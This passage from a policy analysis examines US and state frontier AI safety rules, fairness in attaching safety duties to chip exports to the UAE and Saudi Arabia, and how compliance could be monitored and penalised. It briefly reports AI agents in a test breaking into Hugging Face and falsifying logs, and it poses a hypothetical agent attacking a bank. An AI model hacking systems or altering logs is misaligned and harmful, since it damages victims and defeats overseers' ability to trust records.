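In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer a new model for government testing for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes the order's statement that this part does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration finished its framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

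On September 29 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking. At each company, an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are to check that the controls work. The accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

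For now the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The promised controls do not include telling the government about incidents or planned training runs. Microsoft and Amazon, which run cloud services in the Gulf, did not sign.

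Congress has passed no frontier safety law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Two other proposals show what a federal duty might look like:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
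- The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and that developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model.

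The November elections improved the chances of such a law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is already strengthening the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a binding federal law is unlikely before G42's approval expires in April.

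US states have moved faster than the federal government. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. This requirement matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test.

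New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same computing threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

### The double-standard argument

The Emirati negotiator's reply can be set out in three steps:

1. A state may demand of others only what it requires of its own companies.
2. The United States has no binding federal safety duty for frontier developers.
3. So it can't legitimately demand such duties from the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

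The second step is correct, but it omits rules that state and foreign governments impose on American companies. California's law binds OpenAI, and an official in Abu Dhabi has little reason to care whether a state or the federal government wrote it. The European Union's AI Act also applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. The table compares the duties.

| Duty | Federal frontier rule | California | European Union |
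|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | None, only voluntary testing | Publish a framework and a summary of risk assessments, with no set tests | Evaluate models that pose a "systemic risk" |
| Notice of large training runs | None | None | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| Reporting serious incidents | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Report to the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
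| Limits on large training runs | None | None | None |

The United States could therefore ask the UAE for incident reports without imposing a new requirement at home. A notice requirement would be harder to defend, because the only one in the table is the European Union's. A cap on training runs in the Gulf would have no American or European equivalent.

However, the Trump administration is in a weak position to cite state laws, because it has spent a year trying to override them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already displace state laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group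 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override state laws over the past year has been a statute. Congress has so far refused to help, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The most awkward case for a US negotiator is Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. A Republican wrote the bill, which used the same computing threshold as California's law. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Utah Senate. After calling it "unfixable", the administration would have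 trouble recommending the same duties to the United Arab Emirates.

The argument's first step, that the United States cannot fairly ask abroad for what it does not require at home, is too strong. It would rule out much of what the UAE has already agreed to, since no American law makes Microsoft build a data center at home for each one it builds abroad. It would also rule out the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium, because companies enrich uranium in the United States. Few people would call both promises illegitimate for that reason.

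The fairness objection is more persuasive in a weaker form, which holds that a country should have a reason other than commercial advantage for exempting its own companies from a duty it demands of others. Lower risk is a poor reason here, because American developers make the most capable models. If testing prevents catastrophes, the United States should require it of those developers first.

### Reasons for asking anyway

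The simplest defence is that the UAE and Saudi Arabia can refuse. Buyers and sellers regularly agree to terms that no law requires, and neither government is easy to pressure. Saudi Arabia held out for more than a decade over uranium enrichment. But consent counts for less when one side controls nearly all of the supply, and neither country could get comparable chips from Huawei. Still, a country can manage without training frontier models, so the US demand is closer to hard bargaining than to coercion.

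Consent also settles the question of fairness only between the two governments. If someone used a Saudi model to design a pathogen, people in countries outside the agreement would be in danger too. They would be safer if the developer had tested the model, whether or not the United States required the same test at home.

Washington could also argue that it is responsible for what it supplies, just as someone who sells explosives should ask how the buyer will store them, even where the law doesn't require it. This is a good reason to attach conditions to exported chips, but it supports imposing them on everyone who uses the chips, including Microsoft and OpenAI. American companies would reportedly get most of the UAE's chips, and it would make little sense for the United States to worry about an untested G42 model while ignoring an untested OpenAI model trained nearby.

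A better reason for treating Humain differently is that American companies face scrutiny that it doesn't. The FTC is investigating several large AI developers for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. In November, four non-profits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Democrats in Congress are promising their own investigations. Humain's chairman is the crown prince, so no Saudi regulator or court is likely to put the same pressure on it. A duty in a chip agreement could make up for some of that difference, but it would not make the two cases equal. Investigations and lawsuits mostly deal with harm after it happens, and none of these requires OpenAI to test a model before release.

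Defenders of unequal rules can also point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, while the other members agree not to have them and accept international inspections. In return, those members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India calls the treaty discriminatory and has never joined, but nearly every other country has, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

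The United States also made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty slightly less unequal. Countries such as West Germany feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to the same inspections, except those with direct national security significance. The inspection agreement took effect in 1980. So countries will accept unequal duties if the stronger side gives them something and accepts some of the burden. But more than fifty years after the treaty took effect, the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes still have their weapons, and a Gulf government might expect an American promise of future AI regulation to go unfulfilled too.

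Washington also has less excuse for unequal obligations on AI than it had on nuclear weapons. The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to deal with countries that already had nuclear weapons and would not give them up. American AI developers could accept a duty to test their models without giving up anything comparable, and the largest ones already test theirs.

### Fair demands that might still fail

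A safety clause can be fair to ask for and still achieve nothing. If a chip agreement committed the UAE to requiring notice of large training runs, OpenAI could avoid giving it by training its next model in Texas. Nobody would be safer, and a data center in Abu Dhabi would lose a customer. The UAE could reasonably refuse the clause for that reason alone, even if it thought the United States had every right to ask.

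Saudi Arabia might also accept an unfair cap on training runs because it badly wanted the chips. Its signature would show that it preferred the deal to no deal but would not show that the cap was fair.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people who do something themselves may lose the standing to condemn others for it, but that this doesn't make the act right. By the same reasoning, the United States can't credibly lecture the UAE about untested models, but it could still decline to supply chips for training them.

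An Emirati negotiator might also offer to have G42 sign the White House accord. US negotiators would then have to explain why a voluntary promise was enough for OpenAI but not for G42, which has already published thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promised independent audits.

The explanation would be even harder if G42 had to send its test results to CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research and was recently asked to report informally to the White House. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, even lower than IFP's figure. Emirati officials could fairly ask whether the results would go to scientists or to the president's staff.

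### What recipient governments have said

The Gulf governments have not had to answer a public request for these duties, so their likely responses have to be inferred from broader statements. The UAE has insisted on "sovereign decision-making" in its working group with the United States. But it also signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, as did Saudi Arabia and the United States. The signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, including through testing, and that countries might classify risks differently according to their own circumstances and laws. Both Gulf states have therefore accepted the idea of safety testing, but not that the United States should decide what it involves.

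In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let some data centers in the kingdom host foreign customers' data under another country's law. The draft was meant to attract business, and the kingdom would choose which countries to make agreements with. Still, a government willing to consider this can hardly claim that every foreign rule in a Saudi data center violates its sovereignty.

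Other partners have put more emphasis on growth. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for an approach to AI that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". The signatories could add incident reporting to that approach, but the approach isn't a promising basis for it.

The United States has made its own sovereignty argument. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. If an Emirati law made OpenAI report incidents in Abu Dhabi, a foreign government would be regulating an American company at Washington's request. The UAE might want a written assurance that a later administration wouldn't punish it for enforcing that law.

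### Three kinds of clause

A reciprocal clause would make both governments apply the same duty. For example, each could require developers on its territory to notify its own authorities of large training runs. OpenAI could not then avoid the duty by moving a run from Abu Dhabi to Texas. The governments would not have to exchange the notices, and Washington would probably refuse to, because most would concern American companies. They would tell each other only about incidents that affected the other country.

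This is the fairest solution, but Congress would have to pass a law before a developer in Texas had to file anything. Without one, the Bureau of Industry and Security could try a smaller version by applying the same terms to all recipients of advanced chips in the UAE, including American companies. That would answer the complaint that Washington was singling out G42, but developers in Texas would still not have to file.

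Copying an existing duty would be quicker. The agreement could take California's rule on incidents and replace the state's Office of Emergency Services with an Emirati or Saudi authority. Washington would be asking no more of Humain than California asks of OpenAI. The agreement should include the rule's wording rather than just refer to California law, which Congress or a court might later override. It would also have to address the rule's $500 million revenue threshold, because a state-backed company can afford a very large training run before it earns much from customers.

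The European rules would fill more of the gaps because they require evaluations and notice. They also apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But the administration has promised to spread American standards, so it is unlikely to ask a partner to copy a European law.

Under the third kind of clause, the UAE would agree now to adopt a duty once a federal law imposed the same duty on American developers. For instance, it could promise to require incident reports within 90 days of such a law taking effect. This would remove the double standard, and Washington could obtain the promise while G42 still needed its approval renewed. But the UAE would have no duty until Congress acted, which it might never do.

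The clause would need a separate trigger for each duty. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the UAE would have to require incident reports, but not the NSA-style reviews in the American AI Security Act. The clause should also specify how strong the American law must be. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but on November 19 Trahan proposed letting them keep laws more protective than the act. If Congress passed a weak law that displaced California's, the UAE could satisfy the clause by copying the weak one.

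The best choice for G42's renewal in April is probably to copy California's incident reporting rule immediately and have testing and notice requirements take effect when Congress imposes them on American companies. A cap on training runs should wait until the United States is prepared to accept one itself.

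## Whether compliance could be checked and breaches penalised

Suppose the UAE copies California's incident rule in April 2027, and that summer an AI agent running on G42's chips breaks into a bank in Kenya. If G42 doesn't report the break-in, American officials will have to learn of it some other way before they can decide whether to punish the company. Most of their tools for monitoring chips abroad are meant to catch diversion to China. With some changes, those tools could detect a large training run, but they would hardly ever detect a skipped safety test. Officials would probably first hear of an unreported incident from the victim.

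### What the diversion checks could reveal

| Method | Training run above 10²⁶ operations | Skipped safety test | Unreported incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Show whether a site is big enough | No | No |
| Site visits | Perhaps, if inspectors can read logs and question staff | Only if inspectors can see the developer's test records | Only if staff talk or the records survive |
| Customer checks | Show who might be training | No | No, but they help trace an attack to a customer |
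| Usage logs | Usually, if the logs are honest | No | Sometimes, if they cover network traffic |
| Power records | Can rule a run out, but can't confirm one | No | No |
| BIS officer in the UAE | Only through tips or other people's records | Only through tips | Only through tips |

Chip counts are mainly useful for identifying sites too small to need checking. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 GB300s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, while Humain's 35,000 would need about a month. Washington may soon have better counts for Malaysia than for the UAE. The November remote access rule lets companies with an American headquarters or parent receive chips without a licence in five countries, which include Malaysia but not the UAE, if they report monthly to BIS. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports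 include the recipient, the product, the quantity and the total computing power.

Power records have a similar use. Humain's data center would draw about 100 megawatts, so a 33-day run on all its chips would use roughly:

100 megawatts × 24 hours × 33 days ≈ 79,000 megawatt-hours

Training entirely with 8-bit numbers might halve that. If the meter recorded only 10,000 megawatt-hours in a year, the site almost certainly didn't host such a run. A reading of 79,000 could come from a month of training or a month of answering customers' questions. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Together, the two figures would at least help inspectors decide which sites to visit.

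Usage logs are much better evidence, because a single job that occupies 30,000 chips for weeks is hard to explain as anything but training. Heim and colleagues think operators can probably recognise a training run, but a Gulf government would reasonably want a trial on known workloads, with an error rate, before it penalised anyone on that basis. The logs also have to be stored where the AI system can't edit them. Otherwise they are poor evidence of an incident, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly falsified logs.

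Even full audit rights may reveal little about the models. The validated data center programme included inspections and regular reports, but Chavez, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that it didn't necessarily give a good view of how customers trained and used models. He also found no central body in Washington responsible for monitoring how customers use American AI technology abroad, so even good logs from an operator could go unread.

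A skipped test is harder to detect because testing uses little computing power. Testing a model on 64 chips for a week, a hypothetical example, would use about 0.04% of the chip time in Humain's month-long run. The developer could also run the tests in Texas, so their absence from the Abu Dhabi logs wouldn't show that they had been skipped. The practical check is to ask for the results and have CAISI or another outside tester repeat some of the tests.

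The BIS officer in the UAE is there to help stop smuggling, not to judge biology tests, but might still hear from an employee who knew that a company had skipped them. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers for credible information about export violations, and sent it to the House (New Kerala, 2026). The reward would presumably cover reports of a skipped test only if the testing duty were in a licence or another export rule, which is a decent reason to put it there. June Park told EnterpriseAM that it isn't clear whether Humain has an arrangement with BIS in Saudi Arabia like the one in the UAE.

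### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring more monitoring of exported chips, though only of their location. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site. Eastland reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed that year's.

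The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory system for advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips, or signal-based location checks. Under that draft, Microsoft could perhaps have complied in Abu Dhabi with a certificate, while Humain would have needed audits or location checks. The final text may differ.

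In a signal check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds, its distance is at most:

(200 × 10) ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

The chip can't be in China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, but it could be in Saudi Arabia or southern Iran. A slow reply might also be due only to network congestion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100s, but a regulator would also need to know how often the method raises false alarms across 35,000 chips in daily use.

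The industry has become less hostile to the idea. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply but never put it in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account, and cites a September CSET finding that signal checks were also the cheapest option.

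On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its own tracking software, and would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia introduced it to help customers monitor how their chips perform, and this data could also matter for safety because it might show when thousands of chips were running at full capacity on one job. But the audits Nvidia described cover which chips a company has and where they are, so they would not show whether an H100 in Riyadh was running a chatbot or training a frontier model.

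The Act wouldn't let Washington switch off a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that it forbids kill switches, but the clause quoted there says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring them. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connected. That could give Washington a way to enforce a testing duty on chips already sold, if the law allowed safety terms in the licence. It would also confirm suspicions in the Gulf that the US keeps control of the chips it sells, and buyers who cared about control might pay a good deal to avoid the requirement.

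### The penalties and the chips already delivered

If officials did find a breach, they would have several penalties to choose from:

- BIS could revoke Humain's licence, stopping any shipments still to come. Because it can do this for a single product or user, the penalty could be fairly narrow.
- BIS could remove G42 from the approved-entity list, or simply let its approval lapse on April 6, 2027. G42 could then still apply for licences, so this is less drastic than it sounds.
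- BIS could refuse all new chips to a company, which would hurt more each year.
- An American operator could withdraw its cloud service, which would take effect almost immediately. It would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and it isn't available for clusters that Humain runs itself.
- Nvidia could stop supplying software updates to Humain's clusters. The chips would keep running, but probably with more and more unpatched security flaws, so this penalty might make a theft of model weights easier.

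A private contract might add fines through arbitration. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened import restrictions and a worse export status for countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. It wrote those threats with Chinese customers in mind, and they would be far too severe for a late incident report.

Nearly all of these penalties weaken once the chips arrive. Suppose G42 receives 100,000 chips at the start of each year, each chip lasts four years, and the US government stops deliveries at the start of the third year.

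| Year | Chips G42 would have had | Chips it has after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 400,000 | 0 |

In the first two years after the cut-off, G42 misses out on growth but keeps all the chips it owns. Its 200,000 GB300s could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days, so it could keep breaking the notice rule. By the fifth year it has a quarter of the chips it planned to have, and the gap in computing power would be even wider because the missing chips would have been newer and faster. The threat of a cut-off would therefore strongly deter a company that expects to be training frontier models in three years' time, but do little to deter one that already has the chips it needs for a single dangerous model.

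### Whether Washington would carry out the threat

The US government has been slow to punish even suspected chip diversion. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, for suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times account summarised by Lau and colleagues, they stopped after Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed says it complies with export control law. On November 23, 2026, about a year after the handover and less than a month after the case became a national scandal, Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named. Officials would probably not have acted faster over an untested Emirati model.

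Chavez points out that revoking a licence is politically difficult and financially costly, and comes only after the damage is done. In the Gulf, American companies would bear part of the financial cost. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and has also backed OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic too. EnterpriseAM reports that no Gulf investor owns 5% of Anthropic, the level at which the company would have to disclose the stake. But even a 4% stake would be worth $60 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the low end of investors' expectations.

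Chavez worries that American companies that depend on Gulf money may start to favour Gulf priorities. The investors could then gain some of the leverage that Washington thought it had, even though stakes of that size don't give Abu Dhabi a vote on export licences. The holdings also give the UAE something to lose in a dispute with Washington, since much of its AI wealth would be in companies under American law.

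American data centers in the UAE are a more immediate obstacle to penalties. A penalty on the whole country could harm Microsoft and OpenAI, and one aimed at G42 could still disrupt them because G42 owns buildings they use or plan to use. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the big American cloud companies and the Gulf. Speaking shortly before the midterm elections, he said it was hard to imagine a complete reversal of American policy even if Democrats won the House.

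Defence ties are probably less of an obstacle to penalising a breach than they look. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved the Emirati armed forces separately, so Washington could let G42's approval lapse without taking anything from the military that fought beside US forces against Iran. Emirati leaders might still take the lapse as an insult, given who controls G42.

Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced chip approvals. That remains unproven, and the White House denies any conflict of interest. If the purchase did influence approvals, a threat by this administration to cut off G42 would have little credibility. Even if it did not, the administration will have trouble persuading anyone that a decision to overlook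 a breach was made on the merits. The Democrats have promised an investigation and will control both chambers of Congress from January, so it could easily coincide with G42's renewal.

The US government has reportedly held back chips bound for the Gulf while it pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges. The credible penalty for breaking a safety duty is therefore to withhold further chips until the company files the missing report or runs the missing test. BIS could do this to Humain through its next licence. G42 needs no licence, so BIS has no application to delay and would first have to replace the company's open-ended access with approval in batches.
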